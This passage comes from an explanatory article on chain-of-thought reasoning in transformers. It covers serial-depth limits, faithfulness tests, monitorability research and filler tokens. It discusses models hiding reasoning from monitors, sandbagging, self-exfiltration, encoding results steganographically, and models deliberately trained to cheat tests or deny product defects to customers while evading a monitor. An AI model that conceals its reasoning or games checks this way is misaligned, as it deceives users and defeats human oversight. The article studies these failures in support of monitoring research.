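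He and colleagues tested four-layer models that solved inputs of up to 128 rearrangements when they wrote out each running result. When the researchers replaced the finished chain of results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, about the 1.7 percent expected from guessing. They regard this as the limit their theory predicts for any transformer without its chain. That limit must rest on a conjecture, because a proof that no TC0 circuit beats guessing on this problem would settle the open question of whether TC0 equals P.

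Some of their other results look more like failures of training than limits of depth. Models that wrote only every second running result, or fewer, never did better than guessing, although a model of the same depth could track about 30 items in a single pass. On another task, for which a shallow circuit exists, models without a chain got only a quarter of the long inputs right. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model with dozens of layers, had to follow an object through a series of rotations, with a lookup table for each. On four rotations, it was right 62 percent of the time when it could reason in writing and at most 3 percent of the time when it couldn't, though four lookups ought to fit in that many layers. Even with its full chain, the model failed most of the time on eight rotations, so enough serial depth did not guarantee success.

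The same caution applies to ordinary benchmarks. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 20.6 percent of grade-school maths problems right with written steps, and 5.2 percent after fine-tuning to answer directly. It interprets the gap as early evidence of the serial limit. But those problems take only a few steps, far too few for the asymptotic theorems to apply. The model may have learned arithmetic from worked solutions and never learned to do it without writing out the steps.

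### How much a token carries

Passing intermediate results through text limits how much information each step can pass on. With a vocabulary of 200,000, a token carries at most about 17.6 bits, while a hidden state of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each has room for 131,072 bits, as much as about 7,400 tokens.

In practice, tokens and hidden states both carry less than these maximums. A token carries 17.6 bits only if all 200,000 tokens are equally likely. If the model gives the next word a probability of 90 percent, writing that word conveys about 0.15 bits. A hidden state also holds far less usable information than its capacity, because many of its numbers are redundant and later layers can't use every small difference. The J-lens showed only about 25 word directions meaningfully active at a position. Picking 25 words out of 200,000 takes about 360 bits, or about 20 tokens at 17.6 bits each.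 This figure leaves out how strongly each direction is active and everything outside the J-space, so it is a rough illustration and not an estimate of the total.

The token doesn't have to hold everything that passes from one position to the next. Merrill and Sabharwal note that the model can also attend to all earlier hidden states, which it does through the KV cache. The written token can therefore work like an address. In the Turing machine construction, a few symbols per step are enough because attention uses them to find the right earlier position. In the puzzle, the written 8 determines which table entry the model reads next, and that entry's keys and values may encode much more than a digit.

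But the cache can't carry a result back to an earlier layer. The model can use a result from layer 90 at layer 30 only by writing tokens, each of which carries at most 17.6 bits.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through the text

Korbak and colleagues use this restriction to argue for monitoring. A hard task needs working memory, a place to keep intermediate results for later steps. If a task needs more dependent steps than a transformer can complete in one pass, some result has to go back to the first layer, and the chain of thought is the only route. Carrying out a sophisticated cyberattack, or copying the model's own weights elsewhere unnoticed, probably requires a long series of such steps. A model attempting either should therefore have to put some of its reasoning where a monitor can read it.

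Korbak and colleagues use the term "externalized reasoning property" for the combined claim that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that humans can understand it by default. The first part follows from the transformer architecture, so training alone can't change it. The second part depends on training. Models learn to write from human text, which gives them a strong tendency to use words in their ordinary sense, but Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could come to use tokens with meanings that people can't decode.

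He and colleagues prove that on a sufficiently serial task, any accuracy above what a shallow circuit can reach depends on the content of the chain of thought. They state that the chain doesn't have to be faithful or readable, only useful to the model. A digit needs 3.3 bits, so a model could in principle pass one on by choosing among ten equally natural ways to begin a sentence. The text would then contain the intermediate result, as the argument requires, but a reader would see nothing unusual.

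Opaque serial depth, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalise it, depends on which points in the computation count as interpretable. If tokens count, an opaque path can only go up through the layers or across to later positions. If they don't, the path can also go back down to the first layer, so the depth grows with every token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text, or looking at what training rewarded. Training a model to imitate human writing favours readable text, while rewarding only correct answers gives it an incentive to write whatever helps it, whether or not people can read it.

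Korbak and colleagues point out that written reasoning could be readable and look harmless while the incriminating part happens inside a forward pass. Some dangerous actions may also need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust models with high-stakes tasks. And as models get better at working silently, they can do harder tasks without writing out their reasoning. For example, in a chain of lookups that each produce a digit, a model that can do three lookups per pass needs to write only every third digit, and one that can do thirty needs to write only every thirtieth.

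Those gaps also make the text harder to check. He et al. show that a monitor that grades a step in a single pass can verify it only if the step follows from earlier ones by a shallow computation. If the model has skipped work that can only be done serially, the monitor needs its own chain of thought to redo that work and confirm the step.

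## Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A model may use the six digits of the puzzle's path to compute its answer, 7, or it may write them when it has already reached that answer. The text looks the same in both cases, so researchers change the text, change the prompt or examine the hidden states to tell them apart.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected its written reasoning, which averaged four sentences. They then made the model answer with none of that reasoning, and again with one more sentence each time until it had the full text. If the model gave its original answer before reaching the end, the remaining sentences probably hadn't changed the answer. In a second test, they had a language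 model write a mistake into one sentence and let the original model continue from that sentence. An unchanged answer suggests that it didn't depend on the written reasoning.

They plotted how often the answer matched the original answer against how much of the original reasoning remained, and reported the area above the curve. An area of 0 means that the answer never changed.

| Question set | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Area when cut | Area with a mistake |
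|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic exam) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of elementary science questions, and more than 60 percent of the time on algebra. Reasoning can also change answers without making them more accurate. On LogiQA it barely improved accuracy, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other set except algebra.

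Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with dots, and the model did no better than when it answered immediately. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same. So for that model, the benefit came from the ordinary content of the text, not from the extra positions or information encoded in the phrasing. Newer models, though, gain from filler in some tests.

Cutting the text short shows what a model can do when forced to answer early, which may differ from what it does when it isn't interrupted. Suppose a model that can do three lookups per pass has written 8, 6, 1. If the text is cut there, the model still answers 7 by doing the last three lookups in one pass. On an uncut run, it may well write 4 and 0 and read them back, since that is easier than doing three lookups at once.

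Testing a model by planting mistakes in its written reasoning can mislead in both directions. A model that relies on the reasoning may correct the mistake and keep its answer, while one that doesn't need the reasoning may still follow the altered text. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found the second pattern in five small open models. When they replaced the reasoning with dots, no more than 20 percent of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted reasoning that argued for the wrong answer, more than half of the answers to questions about historical anachronisms changed in every model. The second test alone would have suggested that those answers depended on the reasoning.

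Lanham and colleagues reported that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* later raised a fair objection. A larger model answers more questions correctly without written reasoning, so the reasoning changes fewer answers. The faithfulness score then falls whether or not the model has become worse at reporting its reasoning.

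A more careful version of the cutting test has the model continue writing from each cut many times, and measures how much each added step changes the chance of a given final answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, developed a measure of a step's importance and tried to predict it from the text alone. This worked reasonably well for incorrect responses but hardly at all for correct ones, so a step that looks important in the text may not be.

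Resampling can also miss written steps that the model needs. If a model always solves the digit puzzle when it can write, its chance of ending at 7 is 100 percent before it writes the first digit and stays there after each one. No digit changes the odds, so the method counts none as important, though the model might fail without them. Resampling finds the places where the reasoning could have gone differently, and a calculation with one correct path may have none.

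### Planting a hint

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature, according to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a 2024 essay by the blogger nostalgebraist. The feature changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention it in their reasoning.

Today, researchers usually run this test by adding a hint to the prompt, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, they check whether its reasoning mentions the note. The test is attractive because researchers know one real cause of the answer, the hint they added, without having to examine the model's internals.

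Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in 2025 and found that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, acknowledged the hints it used 39 percent of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test on the same model and got 74.8 percent. It gives three likely reasons for the gap: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model behind the commercial service, and a judge that applied a broader definition of acknowledgment. The hints and the judge are part of the test rather than the model, so a single percentage from a hint test is a poor measure of how reliably a model generally discloses what influenced its answers. In both studies, the model often failed to mention hints it had used.

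The test can also count a run as dishonest when the model never used the hint. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pointed out in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that a model may get a question wrong without the hint and right with it just by guessing better the second time. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on hard multiple-choice science questions without any hint. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second run had included a hint, those 16 would have looked like unacknowledged use of it.

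Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, raise the deeper objection that any short account of a computation spread over thousands of numbers must leave things out, so reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. They first reproduced the omissions in three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80 percent of the cases where it changed their answer. They then applied two other tests to those cases. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer more than 20 percent of the time in many settings and up to 60 percent in one. Making the model unlearn individual reasoning steps changed the answer at least half the time for one model, but much less often for another.

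They also sampled many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses mentions the hint. If c of n sampled responses mention it, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. For hints from a professor, one model reached nearly 0.9 with 16 responses, while the other two stayed below 0.5. For hints hidden in metadata or in black squares next to the right option, more samples hardly helped.

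The 0.9 shows only that the model can mention the hint. If a model mentions a hint in 13 percent of its responses, independently each time, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses is 89 percent. But someone monitoring a deployed system usually gets one response, and in this example that response would leave the hint out 87 percent of the time.

Written reasoning can carry a hint's effect to the answer without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint towards answer A might lead a model to write down facts that favour A, and those facts then lead it to choose A. Zaman and Srivastava found effects of this kind with causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step from the part that bypasses it. In these cases the text helps produce the answer, but a reader can't learn from it why the model chose those facts.

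### Finding the answer before the reasoning begins

If a model has settled on an answer before it starts writing, its hidden states might reveal it. Cox and colleagues looked at the last token before the reasoning, the colon after "Let's think step by step". Their models answered four sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible. At each layer, the researchers averaged the hidden states on questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

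w = average state before "yes" − average state before "no".

For a new question, they measured how closely the hidden state pointed in the direction w. They report the result as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model will answer "yes" scores higher than one it will answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Averaged over the five models, their results come to:

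| Task | Accuracy gained from written reasoning | AUC before the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Social judgments | −0.2 points | 0.996 |
| Anachronisms | 1.2 points | 0.996 |
| Sports | 9.4 points | 0.91 |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 points | 0.75 |

Cox and colleagues take the weak result on logic as a sign that the models work out those answers while writing. Two other results fit this explanation less well. Reasoning helped almost as much on sports as on logic, yet the sports answers were much easier to predict. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on logic, 24 points, but its logic answers were also the most predictable of any model's.

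A probe can predict a model's answer without detecting a decision. On easy questions, a person can predict the model's answer from the question alone. Similarly, a probe might detect that a sentence mentions something impossible, which makes "no" likely, before the model has reached an answer.

To test whether the direction w influences the answer, the researchers added multiples of it to the hidden states while the model wrote. This flipped answers more often than adding random vectors of the same length, especially in the larger models. The random vectors serve as a control because adding a large enough vector in any direction reduces the model to guessing, which flips about half the answers to yes-or-no questions.

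One model, pushed towards "yes" on a question about Lionel Messi, wrote that he is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In other cases where the answer flipped, the model stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Cox and colleagues see the second kind of case as evidence that a model's answer need not depend on its written reasoning.

They concede that part of the effect may be a direct push on the answer token, because they added the vector at every position, including the one where the model gives its answer. Adding it only before that token would be a cleaner test. On one model trained to reason at length, the probe had some success, but adding the vector rarely changed the answer. The experiments make a good case that small chat models often lean towards an answer before they write, at least on easy questions, but they don't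 show the same for a current reasoning model on problems that are hard for it.

### Hints too hard to use silently

Critics have used results like these to argue that people should stop treating written reasoning as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought also present it as a way to interpret the model. Among medical AI papers, 16 of 42 did so. The concern is well founded in medicine, because a model can form a diagnosis in a single pass, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with preeclampsia, and then write any of several plausible justifications.

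METR replies that the standard hints are too easy. A model that can read "the answer is A" and use it in a single pass doesn't need to write out any reasoning about it. Planning sabotage is probably too complex for a single pass, so the necessity argument of Korbak and colleagues would apply to it.

To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One of the harder ones was a fake record of a code change that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR measured the probability each model put on the right answer when it had to answer immediately. It called a clue trivial for that model if the probability was at least 99 percent, and said the clue required written reasoning if the probability was 1 percent or less. All three clues it had copied from Anthropic's tests were trivial for every model.

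METR then attached the clues to competition maths problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B had failed ten times out of ten. The answers were whole numbers that a model was very unlikely to guess, so a right answer almost certainly came from the clue. In 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed how it worked out the clue nor acknowledged using one.

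That standard is looser than the usual one. In METR's example, a model writes that it dreamt it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 to get 23. The stated source of the numbers is false, but a reader can follow the arithmetic. When METR checked only whether the models mentioned the clue, the models often failed to, even on the complex clues.

The design also partly guarantees this result. If a model can't solve a clue without writing but solves it with writing, some of the work must be in the writing. METR still had to find out whether people and other models could read that work, and for these three models they could.

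METR also used another model, OpenAI's o3, to detect whether the first model had used a clue. It gave o3 the maths problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the prompt. The detector caught 99.3 percent of the runs that had used a clue and cleared 96.2 percent of those that hadn't. It did almost as well on trivial clues, which models often didn't mention, presumably because the reasoning never reached a solution to the maths problem. Expert prompters spent 119 hours trying to get models to hide their use of clues, but the disguised reasoning looked so odd that the detector still caught it.

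A false-alarm rate of 3.8 percent would be a burden in practice. If one run in 1,000 involved misconduct, a monitor with these error rates would raise about 38 false alarms for each real case. METR lists other limitations. It had to tell the models quite forcefully to use the clues, which may have made them talk about clues more. The runs with and without clues also came from different problems and prompts, and the detector may have picked up on those differences.

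METR agrees with the critics that a model could carry out simple behaviour, such as favouring some job applicants, flattering a user or acting slightly differently during a test, without any written steps, so its reasoning might not reveal it. The two sides mostly disagree about whether simple or complex behaviour matters more. One remedy METR suggests is to make misconduct harder. For example, a model may be able to lie in one pass, but if investigators question two copies separately, the copies have to coordinate on the same lie.

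*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that harder tasks consistently showed lower monitorability, which is some evidence that harder tasks do not always make reasoning more readable. This result may be compatible with METR's, because METR kept only clues that the models could solve at least 95 percent of the time when they wrote out their reasoning. Models often fail at ordinary hard problems, and the monitor may fail there too.

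### What a monitor gains from the reasoning

METR's detector measured what an observer could learn, which is easier to check than whether the text matches the computation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the announcement of a paper called *Monitoring Monitorability*, extends that approach to 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They come in three kinds:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the prompt or environment, such as adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed.
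- Process evaluations use problems with only a few valid solutions, which human experts list in advance. The monitor has to work out which one the model used.
- Outcome-property evaluations ask the monitor to predict something that researchers can check in the output, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

The metric, g-mean², in its basic form multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor catches by the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that gets 90 percent of each right scores 0.81, and one that flags everything scores 0.

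Intervention evaluations need to adjust for the guessing problem that METR had noticed. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's adjustment. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 20 percent of the time without the hint and 50 percent of the time with it. The hint then accounts for only about 60 percent of the hinted answers (30 of the 50 percentage points), so a monitor shouldn't be penalized for finding no trace of the hint in the rest.

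Even then, chance can look like an effect. OpenAI runs each question 30 times with the change and 30 times without, and if the change does nothing, about half of the questions will still show a small positive effect. Guan and colleagues therefore use 60 percent of the runs to choose questions with a clear effect and score the monitor only on the remaining runs. This correction removed an apparent drop in monitorability for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) late in a training run in the original paper. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging by then, so the metric was measuring noise.

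OpenAI found that monitors did far better in almost every setting when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and final outputs. Monitors that read the chain of thought also gained more from extra time to reason. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. The weakest result was very low monitorability on Scruples, a set of ethical judgments that OpenAI uses to test for sycophancy. This fits METR's concession, since a model needs hardly any steps to lean towards what a user wants to hear.

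To study the effect of model size, OpenAI trained a family of models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often replace a larger one that reasoned briefly, with similar ability and better monitorability. This is plausible because a model with fewer layers has to pass its reasoning through text more often to reach the same serial depth. A 100-layer model that writes 50 tokens and a 50-layer model that writes 101 both allow chains of 5,100 layers.

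The smaller model needs more computation to match the larger model's ability, or is slightly less able with the same computation. OpenAI calls this the monitorability tax. It trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain. The ability tests covered only maths, science and coding, the same areas as the training. The comparison also leaves out waiting time, which some customers would care about more than the extra computation.

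Asking a follow-up question, such as whether the model used the hint in a meaningful way, is another way to get more text and takes less compute. Monitors improved when they could read the model's reasoning about the follow-up, but much less when they saw only its reply. OpenAI infers that models disclose less in their replies to users than in their reasoning.

### Training reasoning to be more informative

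If monitorability depends on how a model is trained, developers might be able to train models to be more monitorable. The obvious method is to reward a model whenever a monitor judges it correctly, but this requires labelled examples of misconduct and teaches the model about one particular monitor. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training signal that doesn't require labelled examples or a particular monitor.

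Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning and O the output. The conditional mutual information I(O; Z | X) measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who has already read the prompt. If it is zero, even a perfect monitor gains nothing from the reasoning. If Y is the property the monitor is meant to detect, reading the reasoning can improve its accuracy by at most √(2 I(Y; Z | X)). For example, if I(Y; Z | X) is 0.02, the gain is at most 20 percentage points.

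Information about the output isn't enough by itself, because it divides into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

The second part is everything the reasoning reveals about the output apart from the property of interest. A model's notes might show what variable names and structure a program will have, but not whether it will cheat its tests. A real monitor can also fail because it misunderstands how the reasoning leads to the output or misjudges the output itself.

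Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, turn this quantity into a separate stage of training. The model writes several chains of thought for the same prompt, each with an output. The reward for each pair is

(1 / output length) × [log P(output given its own reasoning) − log(average P(output given each chain))].

If a model gives an output a probability of 0.9 after that output's own chain of reasoning and 0.3 on average across all the chains, the bracketed term is log 3. If the output has the same probability after every chain, the term is 0. Training therefore gets no signal from a question that the model always answers the same way, even if the model needed the reasoning to reach that answer.

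Two additions constrain the training. The reward stops rising once a chain is among the most informative quarter for its prompt, so the training pressure falls on the least informative chains. A penalty limits how far the output that follows a given chain can change. Without it, the model could score well by using a private code in which an innocent phrase stands for a particular output.

In the hardest test, the researchers started with a small Qwen model they had trained to write incorrect code that passes the visible tests and to hide the errors from a monitor.

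| | Before | New training, no penalty | New training with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Programs that are correct | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| False alarms on other programs | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

With the penalty, the share of programs that cheated without the monitor catching them fell from about 85 percent to about 17 percent. Most of the improvement came from less cheating, since the monitor still missed more than 60 percent of the cheating that remained. Anwar and colleagues swapped chains of reasoning between the old and new models and found that the new model had mainly learned to write reasoning that would have led the old model to correct code too.

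Another model had learned to deny product defects to customers and to disguise its reasons. After the training, its denials fell from 55.6 to 24.5 percent of conversations about defective products, and the share of denials that the monitor caught rose from 39.5 to 93.1 percent.

The method also restored some of the monitorability that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, lost when it was trained to reason more briefly. On hard science questions it recovered 56 percent of the loss and kept 80 percent of the reduction in tokens. On competition maths it recovered only 24 percent. The loss was small, from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale, and the scores came from a language model that rated whether the text looked complete and readable. On three safety benchmarks, where the researchers had not first reduced the model's monitorability, one monitor's accuracy at predicting unsafe responses,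 averaged over safe and unsafe cases, rose by 3 to 10 percentage points.

All of the recovery experiments used models that researchers had deliberately made hard to monitor, so the experiments don't show that the method would fix a problem that arose by itself in a stronger model. They also don't show that the improvement would survive later training or a new incentive to evade monitors. Anwar and colleagues checked whether the training made the model better at controlling its reasoning on request, an ability that could help it hide things. They found no meaningful change on science questions after allowing for length.

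A justification written for an answer already chosen also carries information about that answer, so more informative text did not necessarily produce the answer. Anwar and colleagues therefore also ran the resampling test, counting the chains with at least one passage that shifted the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. For GPT-OSS-120B on hard science questions, the share of such chains rose from 41.9 to 45.5 percent, while the average chain grew from 71 to 115 sentences. They conclude that consequential reasoning became more common, but the 95 percent intervals (35 to 49 and 38 to 53) overlap so much that the rise could easily be chance.

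## Pause and filler positions

A row of dots between a question and its answer carries no information about either. Dots did not help the model that Lanham and colleagues tested, but several newer models answer more questions correctly with them. Theorists have also worked out what kind of computation the dots could support.

Each dot goes through all the layers like any other token, so it adds a column of L hidden states, one per layer. Later positions, including the one that produces the answer, can read the keys and values in that column. In a 100-layer model, 100 dots add 10,000 hidden states but no serial depth, because there are still only 100 layers. The dots also take little time, because they are all known in advance and the program can process them in one pass, whereas it has to finish each written token before it can start on the next.

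### The digit puzzle with twenty dots

The doubling trick solves the digit puzzle by building tables for longer and longer jumps:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one step | 7 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| After two steps | 5 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| After four steps | 9 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

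Suppose the prompt gives the one-step table and asks where six steps from 3 lead. Two rows of ten dots follow, with one dot per digit in each row, and then the position that produces the answer. If each layer can do one lookup at every position, the computation could go like this:

1. In the first layer, every dot copies its own entry from the prompt. The dots for 3 get 8.
2. In the second layer, every dot looks up where that result goes. The dots for 3 get 6, and each row now holds the whole two-step table.
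3. In the third layer, every dot in the second row looks up its two-step result in the first row. The dot for 6 holds 4, and the first row sends 4 to 7, so four steps from 6 lead to 7. Meanwhile, the answer position looks up 3 in the first row and gets 6.
4. In the fourth layer, the answer position looks up 6 in the second row and gets 7.

Apart from the copying in the first layer, this takes three rounds of lookups instead of six.

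The second row is needed because of the causal mask. After the second layer, the dot for 0 holds 5 and needs the two-step entry for 5, but that entry comes later in its own row, so the mask prevents the dot from reading it. A dot in the second row can read the whole first row. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove more generally that a causally masked transformer can reproduce the output of an unmasked one with the same number of layers if it gets one input-length block of padding tokens per layer.

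The number of layers saved grows quickly with the length of the path. With 11 layers and 90 dots, the same method handles any path of up to 1,023 steps, while one lookup per layer without doubling handles only 11 steps.

But the method works only because the model can prepare for all ten possible digits. If the puzzle used ten-digit numbers and a formula in place of the table, each row would need ten billion dots. The model would then have to find the third number before starting on the fourth, and dots wouldn't help. Many searches and proofs are like this, because the result of one step determines the next.

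### What the theorems say about extra positions

Even where doubling works, it needs another layer each time the path doubles in length, so with a fixed number of layers it fails on paths beyond some length. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) makes the general point in terms of TC0, the class of fixed-depth circuits that limits a transformer with no written steps. Adding dots makes the circuit that imitates the model bigger but no deeper, so the limit still applies if the number of dots grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

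Dots probably do help on problems within TC0. Pfau and colleagues look at problems that ask whether some combination of items exists. In their main example, 3SUM, the input is a list of items such as 05, 75, 22 and 13, and the question is whether any three of them have digits that add up to a multiple of 10 in each column. Here 75, 22 and 13 do, since 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10.

The number of possible triples grows with the cube of the list's length, while a layer of attention compares items only in pairs. With dots, the model can give each pair its own position:

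- In one layer, each dot adds up its pair. The dot for 75 and 22 gets 97.
- In the next layer, each dot checks whether the list contains the item that would complete its sum. For 97, that is 13.
- The answer position then checks whether any dot found a match.

This takes six dots for four items and 66 for twelve, and no dot has to wait for another dot's result.

Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that padding lets transformers solve every problem in TC0, which settled a question that Pfau and colleagues had left open. They write each problem as a logical formula whose k variables each stand for a position in the input. Every padding token represents one way of assigning positions to the variables, so for an input of n tokens, n^k padding tokens cover all the possibilities. Each layer then evaluates one more level of the formula. Their transformer is slightly idealised, and the number of padding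 tokens grows quickly. With three variables and an input of 1,000 tokens, the construction needs a billion.

*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) uses a more literal construction, in which each pause token represents one gate or one wire of a circuit. One layer copies values along the wires and the next computes the gates, so two transformer layers simulate one level of the circuit. The pause tokens are identical, and the model distinguishes them by position.

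If the model's numbers have a fixed precision, polynomially many pause tokens let it compute everything in AC0, which is smaller than TC0 because it excludes majority gates. Without pause tokens, it can compute only part of AC0, because it has too few positions to simulate the larger circuits. London and Kanade also prove that pause tokens can't fully replace layers. For any fixed depth, some problems are unsolvable with polynomially many pause tokens but become solvable when layers are added.

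### Learning to use the dots

Pfau and colleagues tested whether training can find the method for 3SUM. They trained a small four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters from scratch. On lists of six items, it learned the task with or without dots. On lists of twelve, the models with dots got every answer right. The models without dots got only 66 percent right, close to guessing, despite training for five times as many passes through the data.

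The dots helped only when the training data also showed the model how to split up the work. In the training that worked, half of the examples contained written reasoning that listed the sums of pairs, and the other half had dots in its place. Models trained on dots alone stayed at about 71 percent on lists of fourteen, as did most models whose written examples worked through the triples one at a time and used each result to decide what to compute next. Pfau and colleagues call this kind of reasoning instance-adaptive, and much of what people write when they solve problems is like this. They concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, but that nothing in the architecture ruled it out.

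A different line of work adds a special pause token to the vocabulary and trains the model to use it on ordinary text. Sachin Goyal and colleagues did the first extensive experiments in 2023. According to *Catch Your Breath* (Galashov, Jones and colleagues, 2025), Goyal's team inserted pauses at random places in the training text and ignored the model's predictions until the last pause in each group. The models did better on question answering and school mathematics, but the gains were consistent only when both pretraining and fine-tuning included pauses.

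Fixed pauses add computation even when a model can already predict the next token well, and they may make its prediction worse. Kim and colleagues instead insert pauses where the model gives the actual next token a low probability. But some tokens are hard to predict because the text could reasonably continue in many ways, and more computation won't help with those.

Galashov and colleagues let the model decide instead. At each step it can produce a "don't know" output, which gives it another pause, or commit to a prediction. In the basic version, the training loss is

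−log Σ P(commits at step i) × P(right token at step i),

where the sum covers all the steps allowed. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 0.8 at once and 0.6 after one pause. Training with a fixed pause counts only the 0.6. If the model puts a probability of 0.1 on "don't know" at the first step, the new loss counts 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.78, and training can raise this further by lowering the 0.1.

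They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, with up to three pauses after every token. The model's perplexity on new text, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, was 10.67 without pauses, 10.36 with fixed pauses and 10.13 with the new method. The gains were modest but almost identical in three repeated runs. With the smaller Gemma 1 2B, the method also did better than ordinary fine-tuning that used as much computation. Although the method is described as "adaptive", the program always processed the maximum number of pauses in these experiments, so the model chose which prediction to use but saved no computation.

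### Filler in models that never trained on it

Ordinary training might teach a model to use filler without anyone intending it. When a model predicts a word badly, training adjusts the computation at the earlier positions that fed into the prediction, so those positions can come to hold results that are useful only for predicting later words. Pfau and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine among the evidence that hidden states at one position help predict tokens several places later. This need not involve planning, because information that helps predict the current word often helps predict later ones too. But Claude Opus 4.6 had a rhyme ready at the line break before it wrote the second line of a couplet, which looks more like preparation.

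If models prepare results at ordinary words, they may be able to do the same at filler characters such as dots. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, tested this on open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, using spaces, line breaks, full stops and other common characters. The smallest model gained up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, and larger models gained less. The 12.4-point gain is the best result from many combinations of character and length, some of which reduced accuracy, so it overstates what a user should expect. Filler worked much better just before the word "Answer:" than just after it, where the model tended to produce more filler. With more than 1,024 filler tokens, accuracy nearly always fell to between 20 and 30 percent, about the same as guessing among four options.

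Larger recent models benefit from filler on harder tasks. In Greenblatt's multi-hop tests, 300 counting tokens (1, 2, 3 and so on) raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18 to 34 percent. He also found gains from repeating the question, which gives the model the same kind of layout as the two rows of dots, though it isn't strictly filler. When the model processes the entry for 3 in the first copy of the digit table, it can't use the entry for 8, which comes later. At the same entry in the second copy, it can use the whole first table, so that position could already hold the two-step result.

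Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on two kinds of problem, multiplying four-digit numbers and evaluating expressions with five to seven operations. The models had to answer at once, after ten solved examples. Here are the percentages of correct answers for five of them, without filler and with the numbers from 1 to 100 in front of the answer:

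| Model | Multi-step arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |

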